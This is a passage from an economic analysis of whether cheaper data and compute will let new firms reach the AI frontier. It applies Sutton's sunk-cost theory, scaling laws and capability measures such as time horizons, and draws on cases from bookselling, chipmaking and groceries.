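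The period is also short and unusual. Investors funded much of the spending, and Amazon did not report a quarterly profit until the end of 2001. The collapse of internet shares in 2000 would have discouraged new entrants however much the leaders spent. Bookselling is a good counterexample to the idea that cheaper entry always brings more leaders, but four years of evidence from one industry cannot show that escalation kept new leaders from emerging.

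### Chipmaking

For decades, each generation of processor chips packed in more transistors at a lower cost per transistor, while the factories became more expensive. ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from a law and economics think tank, puts the cost of an advanced factory at a few million dollars in the late 1960s, a few billion in the early 2000s and $10–20 billion or more today. Six firms now make most logic chips, the kind that run programs, and three of them, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, own the most expensive new factories.

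Combined spending on research and equipment by American semiconductor firms rose from about $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024, yet stayed near 30% of sales throughout. This is the steady ratio that Sutton's model predicts when firms compete on quality. (The 30% itself implies nothing about how many firms the market can hold, because it covers many different kinds of chip and includes firms that only design them.)

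Chip design became less concentrated while manufacturing became more so. Factories such as TSMC's make chips to other companies' designs and charge by the wafer, so a designer no longer has to own a factory. According to ICLE, thousands of design firms emerged where there had been dozens. An AI company that builds on a rented model is in a similar position.

ICLE attributes the concentration to efficiency and warns against treating it as a sign of weak competition, since each new generation of chip technology gives lagging firms another chance to catch up. TSMC overtook Intel this way. Both the efficiency explanation and such changes in leadership are compatible with Sutton's theory.

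Memory chips have the best record of how the number of firms changed. *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure* (Siebert and Zulehner, 2008) counted 15 makers of the generation on sale in 1978, about 24 in the mid-1990s, 15 in 2001 and 11 in 2004. The cost of a plant rose from half a billion dollars in 1985 to about five billion in 2007. The paper estimated sunk costs from firms' decisions to enter, produce and leave, and concluded that demand grew faster than sunk costs until the mid-1990s. Demand growth then slowed by about two-thirds, while sunk costs kept rising.

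That explanation doesn't require quality spending in Sutton's sense. The setup-only formula, N = √(S/F0), also gives a rise and then a fall in N if F0 first grows more slowly than the market and then faster. We can't easily tell which account is right, because each memory maker chose its spending, but one that skipped the new plant would have been left selling obsolete chips.

The cost of entry can also fall over time. *The Competitive Effects of Declining Entry Costs over Time* (Liu and Siebert, 2021) estimates that, for another kind of memory chip, it fell by about 2%, or $40 million, every quarter. At that rate, a firm that waited five years to enter would save a third of the entry cost. But chipmakers' costs fall with experience, so the firm would face rivals that had already lowered theirs through five years of production.

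The chip industry stayed concentrated as transistors got cheaper, but it is a weaker test of cheap inputs than it first appears, because transistors got cheaper as a result of the leaders spending more on factories and research. Online bookselling is closer to the case that interests an AI entrant, since the internet came from outside the book trade and was available to everyone.

### Failures and rival explanations

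The theory failed most clearly in Brazilian manufacturing. Resende (2008), in *Concentration and Market Size*, estimated lower edges of concentration there for 2005. In industries with only setup costs, the edge went towards zero, as predicted. But it behaved much the same way in industries where quality spending should have held it up. Resende used quantile regression, which is less sensitive to single outliers than Sutton's procedure, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

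Resende suggests the reason is that Brazilian firms put little effort into technology. If so, an industry that competes through research in Germany may not do so in Brazil, and there was no escalation for the test to find. This is plausible, but explaining every failed prediction this way after the fact would be too convenient. Checking whether firms in a particular market win customers by spending more is safer than inferring it from the type of industry.

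Concentration can also have causes unrelated to quality. The highest floor in Román's Chilean data belonged to shops selling bottled propane. Three national companies supplied them all, and preferred a few large retailers to many small ones because each additional shop meant more deliveries and paperwork. In the United States, the top five grocery chains increased their share of national food sales from 4.2% to 28.8% between 1919 and 1932, before the supermarket spread. Cheaper transport had let them supply many stores from one network, and they charged less than independents for much the same service. Ellickson found no sign of escalation in this period and attributes the rise to larger setup costs, tougher price competition and the freedom of one firm to own many shops. This case fits neither side of the AI debate well, because a falling cost helped the largest firms without any contest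 over quality.

Habit is another possible explanation. In a 2009 paper that Schrimpf summarises, Bronnenberg, Dhar and Dubé found that a brand's market share varied greatly between American cities but stayed stable within each, and that brands did best where they had arrived first. Miller beer led in Milwaukee, where the company began, and Budweiser led in St. Louis. Early advertising that later entrants could not afford to match would produce this pattern, but so would drinkers sticking with the beer they know. If habit is the cause, a newcomer with an equally good product and an equal budget might still fail.

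The theory is also hard to refute. *Sutton's sunk costs and market structure* (Bresnahan 1992), a review quoted by Ellickson, described the game theory of the previous decade as a "tangled web of delicate informational and commitment opportunities". Sutton avoided this complexity by predicting only a floor on concentration, but any concentrated market is compatible with a floor, whatever made it concentrated. Ellickson also could not calculate in advance how high the floor should be for supermarkets, because there is no obvious way to measure how much more buyers will pay as a result of a firm's spending. The tests show whether there is a floor, but none of them predicted its height.

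### Applying the evidence to AI

These studies show that a fall in basic costs does not always bring more leading firms. It did not in online bookselling, and cheaper transport made the grocery trade more concentrated. Anyone who accepts the entrant's claim therefore needs a reason why AI is different, and there may well be one. An AI developer can learn a good deal from a rival's model, whereas a supermarket chain has to build its own warehouses and nobody can rebuild a chip factory by studying the chips.

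The figures of four to six leaders, or a floor of 35%, do not apply to frontier AI, because they depend on how shoppers respond to a wider range of groceries and what it costs to provide one. A frontier lab may face a much steeper or much flatter cost curve.

Ellickson's method doesn't work for AI either. He compared hundreds of cities, but the frontier labs sell the same models to much of the world, so there are no small AI markets to compare with large ones. The evidence has to come from one market changing over time, as it did in memory chips. An observer in 1995 would have seen the number of memory chip makers rise for most of two decades and could easily have concluded that growth was making room for more firms, but by 2004 more than half of them were gone. Similarly, whether new frontier labs appear over a few years is only weak evidence for or against Sutton's theory.

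Another gap in the evidence is that the internet made it cheaper to open a bookshop but did much less to reduce the cost of building a well-known brand. In AI, both basic models and the best ones need training data. If cheaper data lowers the cost of quality as well as the cost of entry, leading AI firms will be able to spend the saving on better models, whereas leading booksellers had no similar use for cheap premises.

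## Working out which cost falls when data gets cheaper

Cheaper data could lower the setup cost, the price of quality, or both. Tucker and colleagues' paper has a small model of data efficiency that can be added to Sutton's model with a few lines of algebra.

### Added data and multiplied data

Tucker and colleagues start from a performance curve, f(d), which gives the performance of a system trained on a quantity d of data. They assume that more data always improves performance, but that beyond some point each extra unit improves it less than the one before. They leave out the cost of computing, which matters a great deal.

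*Data efficiency* is the performance a system reaches with a given amount of data. They model an improvement in two main ways. In the first, every firm gains the equivalent of c extra units of data, so performance becomes f(d + c). This suits simulated data and transfer learning, where a developer trains a system on one task's data before moving it to another task. In the second, each unit of data counts as m units, so performance becomes f(m × d). Better sensors have this effect, as does active learning, where the developer picks the examples that will teach the system most.

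Suppose a leader has 100 units of data and an entrant has 10. If both gain 90 units, the entrant has 100 and the leader has 190. If each unit instead becomes ten times as useful, the entrant has the equivalent of 100 and the leader has the equivalent of 1,000. Either way, the entrant can now build the leader's old system. Tucker and colleagues call this the *access effect*, meaning that a given level of performance requires less data. The *performance effect* is that a given dataset yields more performance, and the leader gets far more of it when data is multiplied than when both firms gain the same number of units.

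If every firm gains the same amount of data, the gap in performance narrows once diminishing returns have set in. If every firm's data is multiplied by the same factor, the gap stays the same when performance rises with the logarithm of data, but narrows when prediction error falls as a power of data, which is the usual finding for language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) fits an exponent of about 0.24, at which a tenfold increase in every firm's data shrinks the gap in error by about 42%.

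That power-law error curve also contradicts Tucker and colleagues' conclusion that multiplying data by m makes each extra unit more valuable. They reason that each unit then does the work of m units. But the firm is also adding it to an effective stock m times as large, which lowers its value. On this curve the second effect is stronger, so an extra unit reduces error by less than it did before.

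### Why the leader may gain more

Tucker and colleagues give several reasons why firms with a lot of data might still benefit most. The first is that such firms usually have more of what makes AI valuable, such as products and customers. Many of them invested in machine learning because it could improve a large business they already had, such as online advertising. This is a good argument, but it applies equally to any other technical improvement, including faster chips.

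In a winner-take-all market, customers choose the best product, so only the ranking matters. Neither kind of data efficiency changes the ranking if every firm has the same methods. But if a secret method gave the tenfold multiplier only to the entrant in the example, the entrant would match the leader.

Some products, such as self-driving cars, are worth little until their performance passes a threshold. Suppose reaching it takes the equivalent of 500 units of data. A tenfold multiplier on each firm's data takes the leader past the threshold but raises the entrant only from 10 units to 100. A fiftyfold multiplier raises the entrant to 500, so it reaches the threshold too. A rising multiplier can therefore give the leader a monopoly and later end it.

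These arguments hold each firm's dataset fixed, whereas Sutton's firms choose how much to spend.

### Putting data into Sutton's cost formula

Suppose for now that data is the only sunk cost and that it costs p per unit. A firm that wants quality w needs this much of it:

D(w) = D0 + (k/γ)(w^γ − 1)

D0 is the data needed for the lowest quality that sells, and k scales the extra data needed for higher quality. Multiplying the total data needed by its price per unit, p, gives Sutton's cost formula, F(w) = F0 + (a/γ)(w^γ − 1), with F0 = p × D0 and a = p × k.

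If every firm gets c units free, and c is no more than D0, each buys c fewer:

F(w) = p(D0 − c) + (pk/γ)(w^γ − 1)

The setup cost F0 falls by p × c, while a and γ stay the same, so a firm saves the same amount whether it makes a basic product or the best one.

If each unit does the work of m, each firm buys only D(w)/m:

F(w) = pD0/m + (pk/mγ)(w^γ − 1)

Now the price of quality, a, falls by a factor of m. The setup cost falls by the same factor, because the basic product also needs data. Again, γ is unchanged. Halving the market price of data, p, has the same effect as doubling m.

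Added data therefore lowers F0, and multiplied data lowers both a and the data part of F0. Neither change lets a large market support many more firms, because the limit on the number of firms depends on γ.

Tucker and colleagues also allow the multiplier to vary with the size of the dataset, which can change γ. A method that helps more on large datasets makes the highest quality cheaper relative to the middle levels, so γ falls and the market holds fewer firms. A method that works well on small datasets but loses its effect on large ones raises γ, which favors entrants.

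Kim and colleagues found that their data savings were roughly constant across datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, which fits the multiplied version. But frontier models train on far more data. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a coding-AI start-up, lists 33 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. That is about 20,000 times the largest dataset in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so the constant factor may not hold at the frontier.

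### A tenfold saving on a tenth of the bill

Needing a tenth of the data cuts a lab's total costs by much less than a factor of ten, because the lab also pays for compute and staff. A lab might have 100 to spend on quality, of which 10 goes on data. If it has to use data and everything else in fixed proportions, a tenfold saving cuts the data bill to 1 and the total to 91, a saving of 9%. Even free data would save only 10%.

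The lab saves more if it can use data in place of other inputs. Economists often represent smooth substitution with a Cobb–Douglas function, in which output is proportional to data^s × other inputs^(1 − s), where s is data's share of spending. The lowest cost of a given quality is then proportional to p^s, where p is the price of data. With s = 0.1, a tenfold fall in p cuts that cost by 21%, because 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79. The lab's data spending falls from 10 to 7.9, which gets it the equivalent of almost eight times as much data as before, and its other spending falls from 90 to 71.5.

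| Data's share of the cost of quality | Saving with fixed proportions | Saving with Cobb–Douglas substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 11% |
| 10% | 9% | 21% |
| 20% | 18% | 37% |
| 40% | 36% | 60% |

In a large market with γ = 4, a 21% cut in the price of quality pays for a product about 6% better.

Language models probably lie between the two columns. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the most widely used one, the Chinchilla law:

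error = E + A/M^α + B/D^β

M is the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, including E, the error that would remain with unlimited resources. A larger model reduces the second term but not the third, so it can make up for some missing data but not all.

Substitution also determines the effect of cheaper data when the entrant pays more for data than the leader does. A leader collects usage records as a by-product of serving customers, while an entrant may have to buy something equivalent. Suppose the leader pays 10 for its data, the entrant pays 40 for the same amount, and each pays 90 for everything else. With fixed proportions, cutting the cost of data to a tenth lowers the leader's total cost from 100 to 91 and the entrant's from 130 to 94. The entrant's cost disadvantage falls from 30%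 to about 3%. Sutton's model excludes this gain because it assumes that all firms have the same costs.

With Cobb–Douglas substitution, the entrant's percentage cost disadvantage stays the same. If the entrant pays four times as much for data as the leader and s = 0.1, its total cost is 15% higher than the leader's both before and after the saving, because the leader also uses more of the cheaper input.

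### What labs pay for data

Labs buy licences from publishers, settle with copyright holders and pay experts to write examples and check answers. They also buy *reinforcement-learning environments*, simulated tasks that a model attempts repeatedly while software scores the results. Epoch AI sorts AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, with no separate category for data. A company's spending on everything except compute is therefore an upper limit on what it paid for data.

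Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent in AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. The other $2.9 billion went to staff, data and everything else. Some of the compute served customers, so it was not quality spending. The *Private Company Research Note* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training at $4.1 billion, a figure from internal documents that reached the press. Adding the other $2.9 billion puts quality spending at $7 billion at most.

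Data would make up 41% of that if Anthropic had no staff and no other costs, so the true share must be much lower. If a quarter of the $2.9 billion went on data, the share was about 10%, though this is a rough estimate and the figure could plausibly be half or double that. The possible range for OpenAI is even wider. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The rest had to cover much more than data.

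Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books in training, which BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* calls the largest copyright settlement in American history. It paid the first $450 million in August 2026, and the second payment is due by September 2027, according to a court filing cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If all of it fell in one year, the settlement would be large next to the $7 billion for 2025. But it covers past training, and Anthropic now spends about as much on computing every two weeks. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

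Epoch AI also finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Data's share of spending will shrink unless data purchases grow as fast. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. OOAK, the French data supplier, has annual revenue of about $100 million. Labs use many suppliers, but the combined revenue of fifty suppliers the size of OOAK would equal only a tenth of OpenAI's compute bill.

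Purchases of environments could grow that quickly. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that major capability gains were coming from reinforcement learning and that labs were focusing on scaling up the compute for it. A model uses compute every time it attempts a task, so a lab that buys more environments will usually want more compute too. Cheap environments are therefore most useful to a firm that can afford to run them.

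Needing less data can also shorten the final training run, but that run is a small part of research spending. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%.

### Saving data by using more compute

Reports of data savings often leave out the compute that made them possible. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The simplest way to get more out of scarce text is to train on it repeatedly. Kim and colleagues tried this with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Repetition and larger models helped at first, but then the models overfitted, which means they learned the particular text too closely and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse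 than one with 600 million.

Raising weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to about thirty times its usual level fixed this. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model then did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times the data. Kim and colleagues next trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of five such models did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times the data. They estimated that the factor would reach 5.17 with no limit on the number or size of the models.

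These savings required far more compute. The usual rule of thumb for efficient training, 20 tokens per parameter, would pair 200 million tokens with a model of 10 million parameters. Each of the five models in the ensemble had 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times as many. If each made eight passes over the text, which worked best for a single model of 1.4 billion parameters, the ensemble used about 5,600 times as much compute as one pass with the small model.

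Ensembles worked even better on specialised data, which a lab is more likely to have to pay for. Starting from an existing model, Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight models on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. It averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, slightly more than the 39.2% of a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the problem into a public contest. Competitors get 100 million tokens of web text, and the model that best predicts new text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data. The record run that month took about 44 hours on two machines with eight H100 chips each.

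An ordinary pass over 100 million tokens takes 30 seconds, so a pass over a billion would take about five minutes, or under an hour if the model were also ten times as large. The ensemble needed 88 machine-hours, between a hundred and a thousand times as much. Q Labs' own figure of $12 for a 47-minute run implies that the ensemble cost about $1,350 and saved 900 million tokens, or $1.50 per million tokens. That is poor value for web text, which anyone can download, and excellent value for text that experts write. (With larger models the price per token would be higher, because each token takes more compute.)

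Q Labs then achieved the same saving with less training. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved many versions of a model during one long run instead of training every member of the ensemble from scratch, and trained each version partly to imitate the one before. About 56 passes over the text now did as well as 256 had done. Going from 256 to 960 passes with the new method raised the data saving only from about twelvefold to 12.9-fold. An entrant that can afford a few hundred passes would therefore be only slightly behind a leader that can afford a thousand, at least in this experiment.

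An ensemble also costs more to run, since every member processes each query. This was part of Aidan Smith's worry that data-efficient models might have to be larger. But Kim and colleagues trained a single small model on the output of an eight-model ensemble and kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit, which means much of the extra cost can be limited to training.

Compute can also turn old text into new text. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with 5 billion tokens and trained a model that rewrote them as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists or maths explanations. They then trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. Their compute totals include the rewriting, which adds about two-thirds to the compute needed to train on each rewritten token.

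Rewriting helped Roberts and colleagues more when they had more compute. For their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the best mixture was 13% rewrites when they had enough compute for three passes over the original text, and 71% when they had enough for 24. Training only on the repeated originals made the model worse after three passes. Rewriting helped less when they started from a different collection of text, so a lab with very good data may gain less from it.

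Better selection of text saves compute. One experiment trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest compute budget, switching from the 2019 collection to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. Developers had improved the data mostly by collecting more of the web and filtering it better, so the result shows the value of better data but provides little evidence on whether developers can use less of it.

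These collections are public, so an entrant can use them as easily as a leader can. But the experiment probably overstates the benefit of filtering at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a very large model can learn from almost any text, and strict filtering would leave too little to train it without repetition. The experiment's models were also too small to show much of how newer training recipes help, because many of the improvements in those recipes keep very large training runs from failing.

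Repetition, ensembles and rewriting all use compute to save data, so they favour firms with plenty of compute, although the q0 results suggest that this advantage may level off. Filtering public text does not favour those firms in the same way.

### When data is scarce

The mapping onto F0 and a assumes that a firm can buy as much data as it wants at a constant price. If it cannot, cheaper data may change γ after all. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

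In the Chinchilla law, increasing the size of the model doesn't reduce the third term, B/D^β, if the dataset is fixed. Repeating the data helps for a while, but Lovelace and colleagues found that the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats and is worse for larger models. Scarce data therefore limits the firms with the most compute more than it limits other firms.

Suppose inputs substitute as in the Cobb–Douglas case and no firm can get more data. A firm can then raise quality only by using more compute and staff, and the cost exponent rises from γ to γ/(1 − s). If data's share, s, is 10%, a γ of 4 becomes 4.4, and the number of firms in a very large market rises from 3.7 to 4.0. If the share is 50%, γ becomes 8 and the number of firms rises to 5.8. If inputs must be used in fixed proportions, spending beyond the data limit doesn't raise quality. All the leaders then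 stay at the same quality level, and a growing market makes room for more firms, as it does in barbering.

Relieving the data shortage would let the leaders escalate their spending again, as Kim and colleagues' experiment illustrates. With the standard method, their lowest prediction error was 3.75, and using a larger model made it worse. With stronger weight decay, larger models helped again, and they estimated that the error could fall to 3.43, or to 3.17 with ensembles. A lab with spare compute gains most from such a discovery. An entrant might therefore be better off if data stayed scarce for everyone, provided the leaders had no private stock of it.

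Scarcity has probably not capped frontier spending so far. Researchers created the shortage in these experiments by giving their models very little text. By contrast, the developers of recent open-weight models have found 15 to 33 trillion tokens to train on, by Magic's count. Labs also keep increasing their research compute, which they would have little reason to do if it no longer led to better models. A cap is more likely in specialised fields, where good data is scarce and expensive, and cheaper data there could well raise the leaders' returns.

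### Last year's model at half the price

Matching last year's model can get cheaper without reaching the frontier getting cheaper, and the most common error is to confuse the two. Magic's results would be easy to misread in this way. The company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the model after pretraining only) for about $500,000 and with roughly a fiftieth of the compute, by making dozens of changes to its model, training method and data.

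The $500,000 paid for one run. By Magic's figures, its three earlier generations of models used about 41 times as much compute as that run, which would cost about $20 million at the same price per operation, before salaries. Matching prediction error also did not produce an equally capable model. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the $500,000 model solved 31% of the problems on Magic's private maths test, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A larger version that cost about $4 million solved 72%. Magic presumes that its rivals used orders of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning. If so, an entrant would have to pay for that compute too.

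Sutton's model can show how much the two costs may differ. Take the market of 1,000 from the earlier example, with F0 = 10, a = 20 and γ = 4, and suppose that data is the only input. Three leaders each choose a quality of 1.96, and a fourth firm would have to spend 79 to match them. Then a new method doubles the value of every unit of data. The cost of a product with quality 1.96 halves to about 40, but the leaders use the same method to raise their quality to 2.33, and matching them now costs 77.

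An entrant that offered the old quality for 40 would still attract some customers, because its product is 84% as good as the leaders'. But it would earn only 22 before sunk costs, so it would lose 18. That is slightly more than the 17 a fourth firm would have lost by matching the leaders before the breakthrough.

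## Measuring how much capability extra spending buys

The examples so far assumed that γ, the cost exponent, is 4. Its real value for frontier AI depends on r, the percentage gain in capability from 1% more spending, and v, the percentage rise in what buyers will pay for 1% more capability. Spending 1% more raises quality by r × v percent. In Sutton's cost formula, the same increase in spending raises quality by 1/γ percent once quality is high, so γ = 1/(r × v). If r and v were both 0.5, γ would be 4.

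Estimates of r range from about 0.01 to about 2, mostly because different measures of capability give very different results.

### What ten times the compute does to prediction error

If a lab divides its compute between model size and training data in the best proportion, the Chinchilla law needs only one input, the total compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

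error = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The 1.7 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the excess error, which compute can remove. The 1070 sets its size, and the exponent, 0.155, sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

Error here means the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. An error of 1.8 corresponds to a typical p of about 17%.

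A training run of 10^25 operations leaves an excess error of 0.143 and a total error of 1.843. Ten times the compute cuts the excess by 30%, to 0.100, because 10^(−0.155) is about 0.70. But the total falls by only 2.3%, to 1.800, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 15.8% to 16.5%. Another tenfold increase in compute cuts the total by 1.7%.

The compute needed to halve the excess error depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.155, it takes about 90 times the compute. With an exponent of 0.057, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, before the Chinchilla law, it takes about 190,000 times.

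If capability meant only low total error, r would be about 0.01. Unless buyers paid enormous premiums for tiny improvements, γ would then be so high that AI would resemble barbering, where extra spending on quality does little to raise what customers will pay.

### Why prediction error is a poor measure of capability

Many researchers treat prediction error as the best single sign of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that other AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's error figures to support this.

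Models with the same prediction error can differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same error after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining error does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

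An average over all tokens also hides gains in rare skills. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic, which matters for few tokens but which a model has to learn in order to predict them. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and learning the rules raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to nearly 100%. The average error falls by only 0.0023. The fall of 0.043 from ten times the compute could therefore reflect learning eighteen such skills.

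### Small errors and long tasks

A small fall in error can also matter because mistakes add up over a long job. In the reliability example from Tucker and colleagues, a system that succeeds at each task with probability p completes p/(1 − p) tasks on average before its first failure. Each extra nine in p (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) multiplies that number by about ten, so there is no upper limit on how long the system can work unattended, even though its success rate cannot exceed 100%.

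If a job consists of many steps and any mistake ruins it, the difference is just as large:

| Success per step | Expected steps before a failure | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99% | 90% |

Extra nines of reliability take a lot of compute, though. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each token is an independent chance to go wrong, a model's failure rate on a task is roughly proportional to its excess prediction error. The number of tasks before a failure then grows as C^0.155, so r is 0.155. That is about fifteen times the figure for total error, but by the same formula, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% would take almost three million times the compute.

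Developers have probably not spent that much to make real systems reliable. The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning and better training methods, and it assumes that a model never corrects its own mistakes.

### Capability scores and time horizons

Researchers can also measure the relationship between compute and performance without using prediction error. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They represented each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty as numbers, and assumed that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. They then estimated the capability and difficulty values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

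Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with compute by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. On their scale, capability rose as 0.168 × ln(compute), so each tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so 0.39 units is about eight months' progress.

These scores can't be used to calculate r, because their zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 50% higher than GPT-4o's 1.77. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would fit the data equally well, but GPT-5's score would then be only 7% higher.

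METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, so this measure does have a natural zero. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models in November had time horizons of up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks.

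Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon in METR's data is close to exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58). Multiplying 3.69 by 0.168 gives an r of 0.62, so 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.6%. Across the three families of Meta models, r ranges from 0.44 to 0.74.

| Measure | Effect of ten times the training compute | r |
|---|---|---|
| Total prediction error | 2.3% lower | 0.01 |
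| Tasks before a failure, predicted from excess error | 1.4 times as many | 0.155 |
| Capability score of Ho and colleagues | 0.39 units higher | undefined |
| Time horizon | 4.2 times as long | 0.62 |

In percentage terms, the time horizon grows about four times as fast as the number of tasks before a failure (see the second and last rows). This is puzzling because the two would grow at the same rate if a task were a chain of steps and any mistake ruined it. Perhaps larger models are better at recovering from mistakes, or the rate of errors that ruin a task falls faster than the overall error rate. The conversion from capability to time horizon, which Ho and colleagues fitted to a few dozen models, may also be too steep.

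Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can settle how fast AI is improving, because one more unit does not always represent the same amount of improvement. This is a serious problem for judging whether progress is speeding up, but a less serious one for estimating γ, which depends only on r × v. If we measured capability as the square of the time horizon, r would double and v would halve, so their product would stay the same. We can therefore use an r for time horizon as long as v also refers to time horizon.

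### The argument that cheap models will catch up

Gundlach and colleagues think returns to compute diminish so fast that "meek models", trained on small fixed budgets, will approach the performance of the best models. They compare two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. One keeps spending $1,000 on each model while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year.

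Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The cheap developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the frontier developer's 14-fold. Putting those growth rates into the scaling law gives these results:

| Year | Frontier budget | Frontier excess error | Cheap model's excess error | Difference | Ratio |
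|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.110 | 0.295 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 19 |

The difference peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the frontier developer has almost no excess error left to remove. With the older exponent of 0.057, it peaks after about ten years. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that these small differences in error mean small differences in usefulness, a leader's spending buys only a temporary advantage.

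The arithmetic is correct, but the last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion. If errors ruin long tasks, the ratio of the two error rates is what matters, and it keeps growing. In year 15 the frontier model could do about nineteen times as many tasks before a failure. The remaining difference of 0.034 could also still contain fourteen skills like arithmetic.

Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the difference in error, which gives 30 in year 10 and 79 in year 15. Even in year 15, a paragraph would be enough for an ideal observer, though an ordinary reader would need far more text.

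Their evidence from real models was mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best model at any price. But the gap between small models, with about seven billion parameters, and the best ones had stayed the same or widened. The price comparison is weak evidence about cheap training, because a leading firm can spend heavily to train a model that is cheap to run.

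They acknowledged some of these limits. The scaling law describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, and they were unsure whether it would hold for models trained with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data. They also noted that a tiny advantage can decide who wins in competitive settings.

In 2026 the same research group narrowed its conclusion. Fogelson and colleagues proved that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as a test score. On a measure without a ceiling, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is extremely slow. Time horizon grows much faster than that, so by this result the gap in time horizon does not close.

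They illustrate this with a frontier developer whose time horizon doubles every seven months and a cheap developer who follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Both start at the same level in March 2023. After five years, the frontier model succeeds at 87% of four-hour tasks and the cheap model at 41%. After ten years, the cheap model has nearly caught up on these tasks, at 92% to the frontier model's 99.9%, but its time horizon is only about 70 hours, compared with about 14,000 for the frontier model.

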